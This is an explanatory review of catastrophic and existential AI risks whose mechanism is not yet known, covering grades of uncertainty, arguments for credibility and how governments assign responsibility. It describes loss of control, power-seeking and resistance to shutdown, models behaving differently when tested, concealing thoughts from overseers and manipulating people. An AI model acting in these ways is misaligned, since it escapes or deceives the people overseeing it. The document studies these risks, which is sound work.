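# Catastrophic and Existential AI Risks That Cannot Yet Be Specified, and How Policymakers Handle Them

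## Risks known in kind but not in form

An unspecified AI risk is a danger from advanced artificial intelligence whose general kind is known but whose mechanism, the steps leading from an AI system to a harm, is not yet known. The systems involved are general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many tasks, including writing code, answering medical questions and planning trips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, sorts the dangers of such systems into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. Some of the harms, such as fraud with AI-generated content, are already happening. Others are uncertain but could be severe, so policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting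 too long.

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI. It also cites a more demanding one from 1981, in which the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick broke a risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. An unspecified risk lacks the scenario, which makes the likelihood and consequences hard to state too, because both depend on what the scenario is.

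The threshold for a catastrophic harm is partly a matter of convention, and legal thresholds differ. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it at several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risks are the extreme subset of catastrophic risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the best-known definition, which covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanence is the main criterion, so a world war with conventional weapons, though horrible, would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover.

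Bostrom also treats risk as relative to what people know at the time. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people can only act on the best estimate they have. By that standard, a response to an AI danger should be judged by what the people who chose it could have known, regardless of what happens later.

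### Grades of ignorance

In the mildest kind of ignorance, the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known. The economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) begins with a die, where reasoning alone gives a one-in-six chance, and then discusses house fires, where insurers calculate the probability from the records of many similar buildings. Nobody knows which house will burn, but the insurer can still set a premium. Similarly, if a company uses an AI model to read invoices and its staff have checked a hundred thousand of them by hand, they know the error rate and can budget for mistakes, at least while new invoices resemble those they checked.

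In the next kind of case, people can describe the outcomes but have no sound basis for estimating the odds. Knight's example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The expansion may or may not be profitable, and the decision is "so entirely unique" that there is no table of similar cases to consult. Knight reserved the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and used "uncertainty" for the rest, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

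The AI counterpart is a terrorist who uses a model as an expert adviser on biological weapons. The event is easy to describe, but there is no track record from which to estimate its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an exercise in which researchers at the think tank RAND had teams play hostile groups planning a biological attack. The researchers found in 2024 that access to a language model made little appreciable difference, but they had tested only particular teams with the models of the day. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The feared outcome was the same in both years, but its probability had very likely changed, and without a track record no one could calculate by how much.

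In the third grade, the list of outcomes is itself incomplete. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King write, "We often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen." In an article from the same year, Kay gives the invention of the wheel as an example. Nobody could have put it on a list of future events, because describing it well enough to list it would have meant doing most of the work of inventing it.

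Users of an early version of ChatGPT found that when they asked it to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied with a definition of the word "distribute". *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites this as an example of behaviour that developers had not known about. It was harmless, but this kind of failure would not have been on a tester's list of likely faults.

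Carpenter and colleagues use "radical uncertainty" for this third grade alone, while Kay and King use it more broadly. They contrast it with "resolvable" uncertainty, which a person can remove by looking something up or can represent with a known probability distribution, and they count vagueness and ill-defined problems as radical too. A pandemic also qualifies on their account. Kay points out that many people expected one, yet he thinks it senseless to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. The narrower usage is more useful for AI because the two kinds of ignorance call for different work. Analysts can gather evidence about an event they can describe, but if nobody has described the event, they first have to find it. "Deep uncertainty" is the usual umbrella term for both. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that certain AI technologies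 present deep uncertainties more than risks, which is awkward for laws, such as the EU's AI Act, that sort systems into tiers of risk.

Many economists reject the distinction. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea of subjective probability between the wars, and by the 1960s Milton Friedman was writing that Knight's distinction was not valid, since one may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. The supporting argument is that anyone whose choices do not fit a consistent set of probabilities will accept some series of bets, called a "Dutch book", that is certain to lose money. Kay replies that rational people decline most bets. That is a fair reply about private life, but it is weaker when applied to government, since a regulator who leaves a technology alone has also placed a bet. However, Friedman was writing about "every conceivable event",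 and the third grade concerns events that nobody has conceived. An analyst can still assign a probability to "something that is not on my list", but nobody could learn from that number how bad the event would be or which safeguard would stop it.

### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

Carpenter and colleagues sort harmful events into three groups: those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those known only to God, a description the paper borrows from a Latin phrase. This sorting makes risks known in kind but not in form easier to work with, and it is also the basis of a mathematical model of catastrophic losses.

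Their example of the middle category comes from the US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the hour, 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 and the wind direction. No such attack has happened in any city, but an insurer can still work out which of its clients would be under the radioactive plume and how much they would claim.

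Events move between the classes. People imagined human flight before they achieved it, and a group writing scenarios can move an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one. Some events seem to go directly from unimagined to real. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and learned of the danger only by creating it.

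The model simplifies by assuming that events move through it in only one direction and that nobody forgets anything. In real institutions, staff leave and files go missing, so officials may have to imagine again what their predecessors had already written down. The model also has no way to remove an imagined event that turns out to be impossible, like the burning atmosphere. Removing such events is important for AI because a list of imagined catastrophes that only grows will eventually stop helping policymakers set priorities.

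The opposite temptation is to treat the observed class of risks as complete. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing in memory. The record of AI harms is only a few years long and contains scams, fake intimate images and cyberattacks. Someone who reasoned from that record alone would conclude that AI can't cause much worse harm.

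### How much of the path has a name

"Unspecified" is a matter of degree, and the AI dangers that people argue about sit at quite different points on the scale.

The weapon route is close to fully specified. Chin draws it as a flowchart from a hazard (a model with the relevant abilities) to an event (the release of an agent) to a consequence (mass injury and death). Carpenter and colleagues write a chemical version as a story, in which an attacker gets a design from a model, finds a laboratory and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway. This level of detail is useful because policymakers can try to intervene at each step, through the model's refusals, access to the laboratory and detectors in the subway. Gaps remain, however, and Carpenter and colleagues ask what a biological weapon designed with AI would look like. Chin noted in September 2025 that nobody had credibly claimed that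 a model was suggesting previously unknown routes to such a weapon, so the mapped route may be the familiar one with advice from AI added.

A policymaker learns much less from the term "loss of control." It describes an outcome, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it, but not how that would come about. Chin distinguishes a sudden form from a gradual one, which helps because an abrupt escape and a slow handover of decisions would show different warning signs, but each could still happen in many ways. According to a summary of the 2026 safety report published by ASIS, an association of security professionals, some experts call loss of control implausible, while others find it likely enough to worry about. Chin also criticizes writers on human extinction from AI more broadly for mostly describing it in vague terms, with few concrete steps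 leading from present systems to extinction.

At the far end is "something else", which names neither an outcome nor a route.

Each detail added to a risk scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. Bostrom suspected that people who have learned about the future from films have a "good-story bias", which leads them to overrate dramatic scenarios and neglect dull ones. If he was right, vivid AI scenarios get some of their attention because they are vivid, and risks that no one has yet specified probably get too little.

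### From "something unforeseen" to AI

The practice of including unforeseen causes in lists of existential risks goes back at least to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which lists eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, the seventh being "Something unforeseen". "We need a catch-all category", Bostrom writes, adding that it would be foolish to feel confident of having anticipated every significant risk. Bostrom ranked the entries roughly by probability, while warning that the order was meant to start a discussion, and placed an unforeseen cause above natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming. The paper includes the same catch-all in its three other categories of disaster, in which humanity survives but never reaches its potential, reaches only a narrow and poor version of it, or slowly loses what it values.

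"Badly programmed superintelligence" had its own entry, in fourth place, separate from the catch-all. The entry described a mechanism in which people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device. Later writers added a catch-all for unknown risks within AI itself. In a 2023 passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote, Toby Shevlane and colleagues list "unknown threat models" among the limits of risk-based regulation. They argue that very capable models could find creative strategies of their own and that it is difficult to foresee every plausible path to extreme harm. Carpenter and colleagues would replace "difficult" with "impossible". Chin's survey of existing taxonomies includes one that covers systems acting with growing independence and allows for harms not yet identified.

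Bostrom's unforeseen disaster had no known source, so there was nothing to inspect. Applying the category to AI changed it, because the source is in known companies and data centres, but the path from there to the harm is unknown. Governments can test, monitor or restrict a source without knowing how it would cause harm.

### Why AI models invite this kind of ignorance

Most machines are built to a design, so an engineer can say what each part of an aeroplane is for, and a programmer can do the same for each file of a search engine's code. Developers instead train a general-purpose AI model on very large amounts of text, images or sound. Whenever the model's output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, known as weights. Over many repetitions, the model picks up patterns that no one wrote in. Touzet and colleagues describe the result as "grown"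 through an optimisation in billions or trillions of dimensions, and note that developers have no first-principles blueprint from which to predict what it will do.

A model's abilities can surprise the people who made it. CFG acknowledges that performance mostly improves gradually as developers build larger versions, but occasionally a skill appears or improves sharply, as happened with answering questions in Farsi and with complex arithmetic. Testing catches only some of these surprises. One lie in a hundred tests is enough to show that a model can lie, but a hundred tests without a lie show only that it didn't lie in those situations. Testing has also become harder recently, according to Bengio and colleagues, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

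The risks also depend on how people use AI systems. By early 2026, at least 700 million people a week were using the leading systems, for purposes that the developers did not choose and could not list. Other companies connect the models to web browsers, memory and payment systems, or set several of them to work together. Standard tests miss risks that arise in new domains and tasks, and Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks in testing does not mean the risks are low.

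A risk can be specified even when its source is opaque. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without fully knowing how they work. In the comparison that Carpenter and colleagues draw, a regulator who worries that a new drug might damage the liver knows what liver damage is and how serious it can be. The open question is how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to build the diagnoses, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. It also helps that drugs act on bodies, which fail in a fairly limited number of ways, whereas a general-purpose model acts on whatever its users connect it to, and nobody has listed the ways those things could fail.

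## Judging whether a danger without a known mechanism is credible

Someone who wants a government to act on an unspecified danger has to give a reason for taking it seriously without describing how the harm would happen. It isn't enough that nobody has listed the ways a general-purpose model could fail, since possibly none of them would be catastrophic. People usually point to an analogy with losing to a stronger opponent, the record of earlier technologies, or the number of informed people who are worried.

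"Credible" here means worth investigating and preparing for, which is a lower bar than "probable". Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, used the word this way in a 2026 lecture in Toronto. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that he declined to say how probable a catastrophe is but called one "credible and plausible enough" to prepare for regardless.

### Losing to a stronger player

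In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict either side's next move, and would make the same guess for both, but he still expects Kasparov to win. A draw or a loss would count against that belief. Similarly, when a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know, the visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport.

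*Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, updates the example with the chess program Stockfish 17, and extends it to AI systems that steer events in the real world. That extension needs four premises:

1. People can predict where a capable actor will end up without predicting its steps, if they know what it is aiming at and how good it is.
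2. Developers will build AI systems that are better than people at steering real events.
3. At least one of these systems will aim at something incompatible with human survival or control.
4. Its advantage in skill will outweigh people's advantage in resources.

If all four hold, people should expect to lose by moves that nobody could have named beforehand.

The premise that an outcome can be predicted without predicting the steps leading to it is sound. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that it holds even for a thermostat. Nobody knows when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature. The same commenter adds that confidence in Kasparov comes from his track record. No AI system has a track record of defeating humanity, so confidence that one would win has to rest on the argument's other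 premises.

The psychologist Steven Pinker questions whether AI will become good enough, arguing that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) quotes this objection and replies that each generation of models has been better than the last across many skills at once. He also notes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This reply answers Pinker's point about uneven abilities better than his point about experiment, because mathematics needs no experiments, whereas building a new weapon or winning over a parliament involves trial and error in the world, which takes time.

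A related objection is based on chaos. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes a writer named Lawrence, who observed in 2016 that forecasts of complex systems become unclear beyond a certain horizon, however good the forecaster is. This limits long-range plans, but a thermostat works without a forecast by adjusting as conditions change, and a capable AI system could do the same.

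The premise about aims is weaker. Yudkowsky could predict the result because he knew Kasparov's goal, but nobody can be sure what a future AI system will pursue. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ideas meant to fill this gap. According to the "orthogonality thesis", any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. According to "instrumental convergence", many different goals share sub-goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, so one can guess at some of a system's behaviour without knowing its final goal. These ideas suggest that a conflict is possible, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that they don't imply that every capable system must seek power or resist being stopped. Whether a system does so depends on its design and the constraints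 around it.

Resources also matter. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a rough calculation for AlphaZero, a chess program with an estimated Elo rating of 3,500. Playing without its queen should lower its rating by about 2,000 points to 1,500, far below a grandmaster's 2,500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game. For AlphaZero's 1,000-point deficit, this is about 0.003, equivalent to three wins in a thousand games.

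That is an extrapolation, not the result of a match, and it assumes that a queen is worth the same at every level of play. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also on If Anyone Builds It, points out that Magnus Carlsen could give most people a rook and still beat them. The two examples are compatible because the result depends on how the gap in skill compares with the handicap. AI's handicap is now very large because people own the power stations, the factories and the weapons, but it shrinks whenever someone gives an AI system a bank account or control of a machine.

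The chess argument therefore answers the objection that if you can't say how you would lose, you have no reason to expect to lose. It doesn't show that anyone will build an AI that could outmatch people.

### An invention chosen for its safety

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 a team led by the American engineer Thomas Midgley found a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither flammable nor toxic in ordinary use. Over the following decades manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans.

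In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where CFCs go after their release. The gases hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone and is not used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 researchers from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen far more than anyone had calculated. The extra loss came from reactions on icy clouds in the polar stratosphere, which the 1974 work had left out.

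Chemical inertness made CFCs safe in a kitchen but dangerous in the stratosphere, so no amount of testing refrigerators would have exposed the problem. Midgley's team could not have described the mechanism either, because the first theory of how the ozone layer forms dates from 1930. As in the mousepox experiment that Bostrom describes, competent people caused a harm they had not considered.

People who reason from such cases to AI argue that powerful new technologies have repeatedly caused serious harms their makers did not foresee, and that AI probably will too. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some unforeseen harm, but a much weaker one for expecting catastrophe. People remember CFCs, leaded petrol and asbestos because they went wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the inventions whose worst side effects were minor. None of the cases ended humanity, either. This is less reassuring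 than it sounds, since nobody would be left to record a case that had, but it means that the historical record can't provide an example of human extinction caused by technology.

The ozone case also ended fairly well, with governments agreeing to cut CFC production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Sienicki and Sienicki give similar examples of adaptation from aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, and conclude that these prove improvement is possible, but not that it will be adequate for AI. Scientists discovered how CFCs destroy ozone 46 years after the chemicals were invented, and the treaty followed 13 years later. The world had time for this delay because ozone was disappearing slowly. So the main question is whether an unforeseen harm from AI would leave as much time, and we can learn little about that from past inventions.

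Sceptics can also cite the case, because governments ignored the general possibility that a new gas might do something unexpected, but acted once chemists gave them a specific mechanism.

### What expert worry can prove

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the signatories included the three most cited living scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

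The statement mentions no mechanism, so someone who fears engineered viruses and someone who fears machines escaping human control could both sign it. This is probably one reason so many people did. It also means that a signature does not show support for any particular account of the danger.

Geoffrey Irving has since given a fuller account of this kind of worry in a *TIME* essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Irving was then chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. The essay puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, a figure Irving says is not meant to be precise but uses to convey that several basic debates about AI remain open. Irving expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and concludes that development should be paused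 now.

Irving partly specifies the danger. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of the essay, lists four skills that Irving thinks would be enough: hacking, persuasion, concealing thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination between AI agents. Irving adds that these are close to what companies already train for. But the list does not show how these skills would lead to everyone's death.

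In an interview with Reed (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Irving gave a clearer reason for expecting the debates to stay open, one that readers can assess without trusting Irving. All of companies' evidence about controlling their models comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. Irving expects a "phase shift" once models surpass their supervisors, and doubts that good behaviour will carry over automatically, partly because an early DeepMind chatbot that answered factual questions politely would also write racist poems. If Irving is right, the decisive experiment is to build the system that people are worried about.

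The 50% figure is harder to defend, because an open debate does not make the odds even. People still debate many claims that nobody would bet on at even odds.

Expert concern shows that worry about AI is not just a product of films or of ignorance about how the systems work. It may also reflect evidence that outsiders lack, since people inside the companies see models before the public does. Some of those who raise concerns also make personal sacrifices to do so. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to the subject in September 2026. Giving up a job is good evidence that a person is sincere, but not that they are right.

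Expert concern is limited evidence of extinction risk. Forecasting extinction requires knowledge of neural networks and also of how epidemics spread or whether states survive a collapse in trade, and training neural networks teaches people very little about those other subjects. The experts' opinions also aren't independent. Many of the worried have read the same arguments and worked in the same few places, so a thousand signatures carry much less information than a thousand separate investigations. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, another forum post, objects more bluntly that counting experts, who have the same cognitive biases as everyone else, is a poor substitute for evidence.

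The experts also disagree. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on superintelligence, describes an "enormous gap" between distinguished scientists on the question. Researchers disagree even within the same institution. Three of the four researchers who wrote the best-known reply to the 2023 statement work at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. An official who defers to experts will have to choose which ones, and the only good way to choose is to look at their reasons.

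### Asking for a mechanism

A detailed warning about AI sounds like a film plot, but a warning without detail sounds vague. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a detailed example, the ending of the scenario "AI 2027", in which an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. It is fairer to ask what conditions a catastrophe would need than to ask exactly how it would unfold.

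Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues take this approach to extinction by a "rogue" superintelligence in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the 2023 reply mentioned above, published in the magazine *Noema*. They list the ways one species has driven another extinct (competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment) and argue that none applies to current AI. AI systems do not compete with people for energy and chips, because people supply both. To do without people, AI would need fully automated mining, shipping, chip-making, power plants and data centre construction, along with the logistics that connect them. To kill people by force, it would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. Each of these developments would take years and be visible, so each is a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

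This is a serious argument because it replaces a vague fear with things that people could watch for. But a checkpoint only helps if people recognise it and are willing to stop there. Full automation of the economy will arrive through thousands of separate purchases, each profitable for the buyer, and nobody will announce it on a particular day. Relying on the list of causes of extinction also raises the Lucretius problem again, because it is a list of past events.

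Richards and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence would recognise its dependence on people and preserve them. That dependence would give it a reason to keep people alive and working, but not necessarily to leave them in charge. Nor would it protect people from a system that makes a disastrous mistake. Richards and colleagues consider whether AI could manipulate people into building or deploying things for it, and recommend the sort of training and software that people now use against phishing. These measures would be useful in any case, but it is hard to know how well they would work against something more persuasive than any human.

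In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki sort claims about AI catastrophe into three levels, each further from direct evidence than the last. "Observed mechanisms" include AI systems using tools and carrying out long sequences of actions, and failures spreading through connected networks. "Plausible extrapolations" concern what might happen as systems become more autonomous and institutions depend on them more. "Existential outcomes" are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence. Evidence for one level does not automatically support claims at the next, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask for an argument at each step.

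The last step is where they find most warnings thin. People are spread over the whole planet and live in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would probably leave survivors. An argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. They express the structure as an identity:

P(E) = p(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, p is its probability, E is an existential outcome, and Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. The final term covers existential outcomes that occur without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula. It is useful because it separates p from Q. Somebody who says "AI could crash the world's power grids" has made a claim about p but not about Q.

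One proposal for making the risk testable is to measure narrower quantities, such as the chance that operators detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time. An unspecified danger has no such behaviour to test for, but much of what happens after the first failure does not depend on how the trouble starts. Analysts can ask how quickly operators could shut down a widely used model, or whether a hospital could run without it, without knowing what would go wrong first. A reasonable demand for a mechanism therefore allows the first failure to be unexplained but requires reasons for everything after it.

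### Would the same reasoning condemn anything?

A critic can object that if a danger does not need a known mechanism to be credible, people should also fear smartphones, new vaccines and new foods. Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the risk outranks every other problem however unlikely it is. They note that asteroid strikes receive relatively little money because they are improbable, even though they have happened.

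This answers anyone who says "the chance is tiny but the stakes are infinite". That reasoning is also faulty because it works equally well in reverse. A cancelled AI model might have helped to stop a pandemic that kills everyone. If a mere possibility is enough, it counts against stopping AI as much as against building it, and the two arguments cancel out. But Irving and Christiano don't argue from a tiny chance, so their argument needs a different answer.

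Richards and colleagues also suspected that most researchers would not want to stop all AI research, and asked why not if they really believed in the danger. This objection was weaker by 2026. Irving wants a pause now, and the essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), published by Imagining the Digital Future, calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems. A researcher may also want everyone to stop but see no point in stopping alone.

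The three arguments for credibility differ a lot in how well they distinguish AI from other technologies. Induction from past technologies hardly does so, since it applies to every invention. CFCs were dangerous because they spread everywhere, lasted a long time and affected something everyone depends on, and the induction is more selective if it is limited to technologies that share these traits. General-purpose AI clearly spreads everywhere, and institutions are coming to depend on it. Whether its effects would last is less clear, because a company can withdraw a model, unlike a gas that has been released.

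Expert alarm is more selective, because the people building a technology do not usually sign statements about extinction. The blog post *On AI Doom* checks the common objection that every generation has expected the end of the world. It finds that scientifically serious fears of human extinction began with nuclear weapons. That leaves too few cases to say how often such fears are justified.

The stronger-opponent argument is the most specific to AI because it applies only to something that pursues goals and could outperform people. That excludes ordinary products and even nuclear reactors. It also excludes the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The collider had no goals, and physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without any such result. There is no similar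 natural evidence about superhuman AI. But the argument singles out AI only because of its premises about skill and aims, which are the ones that people dispute.

### Decisive and accumulative routes

Most of these arguments assume a single dramatic event. Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and traces it to writers such as Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Under the alternative, "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

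Kasirzadeh describes the process using systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. It starts with a small disturbance, such as a software bug in one model. The disturbance spreads to connected systems, much as a trading error sets off automated responses in a financial market. Feedback then amplifies it as each system builds on another's faulty output. Finally, the whole network crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

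The accompanying thought experiment is set in 2040. Fabricated content has nearly ended rational public debate. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has changed how people behave in public, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would be an existential catastrophe alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

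If catastrophe can come about this way, it is a mistake to demand a single story. Kasirzadeh compares it to climate change, where each emission is minor. Similarly, no particular spray can caused the ozone hole. The checkpoints in the *Noema* essay would also miss such a catastrophe, because a society can become fragile long before anyone automates the whole economy. Richards and colleagues want governments to work on surveillance, manipulation and economic disruption instead of extinction. On Kasirzadeh's account, that work would also reduce existential risk, which leaves the two camps less to disagree about.

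The accumulative hypothesis has its own gaps. Kasirzadeh does not try to say where the critical thresholds lie, and without them it is hard to tell a society heading for collapse from one in temporary decline. The claim that the collapse would be permanent also needs support. Kasirzadeh uses a 2010 study of cascading network failures by Buldyrev and colleagues to explain how a local failure spreads. Sienicki and Sienicki cite the same study but caution that such findings do not show that an AI-driven cascade would cause extinction or prevent recovery. Policymakers can reasonably stop asking for a single account of how the catastrophe would happen, but they should still ask why the damage would spread and why people could not repair it.

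### A short test

Someone faced with a claim of unspecified danger can ask six questions:

1. What is the source of the danger, and could anyone inspect or restrict it?
2. What property of the source could produce harm on the scale claimed?
3. Why might people fail to notice or stop the harm in time?
4. Do the reasons support the full harm claimed, or only a lesser one?
5. With the name changed, would the same argument condemn a technology that turned out to be harmless?
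6. What finding would make the person less worried?

The claim "AI will do something terrible that we can't imagine" identifies a source of danger but leaves almost all the other questions unanswered. Irving's warning is much better. Irving names the skills that would matter and explains that trouble might come too late to correct, because no test on today's models covers systems that surpass their supervisors. Irving also told Reed what kind of result would help, such as showing that one family of training methods works where another fails. The warning is weakest on the fourth question, because the four dangerous skills do not explain why nobody would survive.

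In 1928, the claim that CFCs might have some unknown effect would rightly have failed this test, because people could say the same of any gas. But a chemist could have said that CFCs barely break down, that factories were about to make huge amounts of them, and that nobody knew where they would end up. That would have justified measuring how much was building up in the air, though not a ban. Nobody took those measurements until the early 1970s.

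## Deciding whether it needs a category of its own in government

In 1928 no government department had the job of finding out where CFCs went, which is one reason nobody measured them. An AI danger that passes the test above also needs someone responsible for it, with staff and a budget. Governments usually assign responsibility by category, with floods going to one department and terrorism to another, so officials have to decide whether a danger with no known mechanism fits an existing category or needs a new one.

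### From Bletchley to the evidence dilemma

Governments began to treat these risks as a group in November 2023, when the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", meaning in the most capable general-purpose models. They expected serious risks from deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, partly because the capabilities involved "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing. They also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, but as broader effects of AI. Governments therefore distinguished frontier risks from the start largely because they were so poorly understood.

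The Declaration imposed no legal duties. The summit's main product was the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it, and the UK's AI Security Institute shares the secretarial work with Mila. The report makes no policy recommendations. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The February 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a new UN panel would cover broader concerns.

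Policymakers face an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is fairly mild for AI-written scams, because victims complain, banks count the losses, and ministers can tighten the rules after a bad year. It is severe when the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. The best reason for handling unspecified risks separately is that the usual procedure, in which policy follows evidence, may never get started.

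In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) restated the dilemma. The General Assembly had created the panel the year before. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its brief is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. According to the panel, policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but by the time it exists "it might be too late to make them". This version leaves out the drawbacks of acting too early, which makes it a stronger argument for acting soon. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, drew that conclusion at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

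The two reports share contributors, so neither independently confirms the other. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the safety report. The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but catastrophe is one topic among many in a remit that also covers child safety and farming.

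### What the UK's rules leave out

Neither body can make anyone responsible for a danger. National governments have to do that, and the UK is a useful case because it has published a lot about how it decides.

The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes how the assessment works. Each risk has a lead department, which assesses the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that is still plausible. Officials then plot the scores on a grid and use them to decide what to plan for.

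This system reportedly excludes any risk that is more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, which is roughly accurate for the older rules. A methods paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires a "credible possibility" that the event will occur within two years, which generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, however, a department can instead offer credible evidence that someone has the intent and the capability, and that the country is vulnerable. The risk of a terrorist using AI to make a weapon could be listed on that basis, without a probability estimate. It is much less clear that the risk of an AI system acting on its own could be, unless officials were willing to call the system a perpetrator with intentions.

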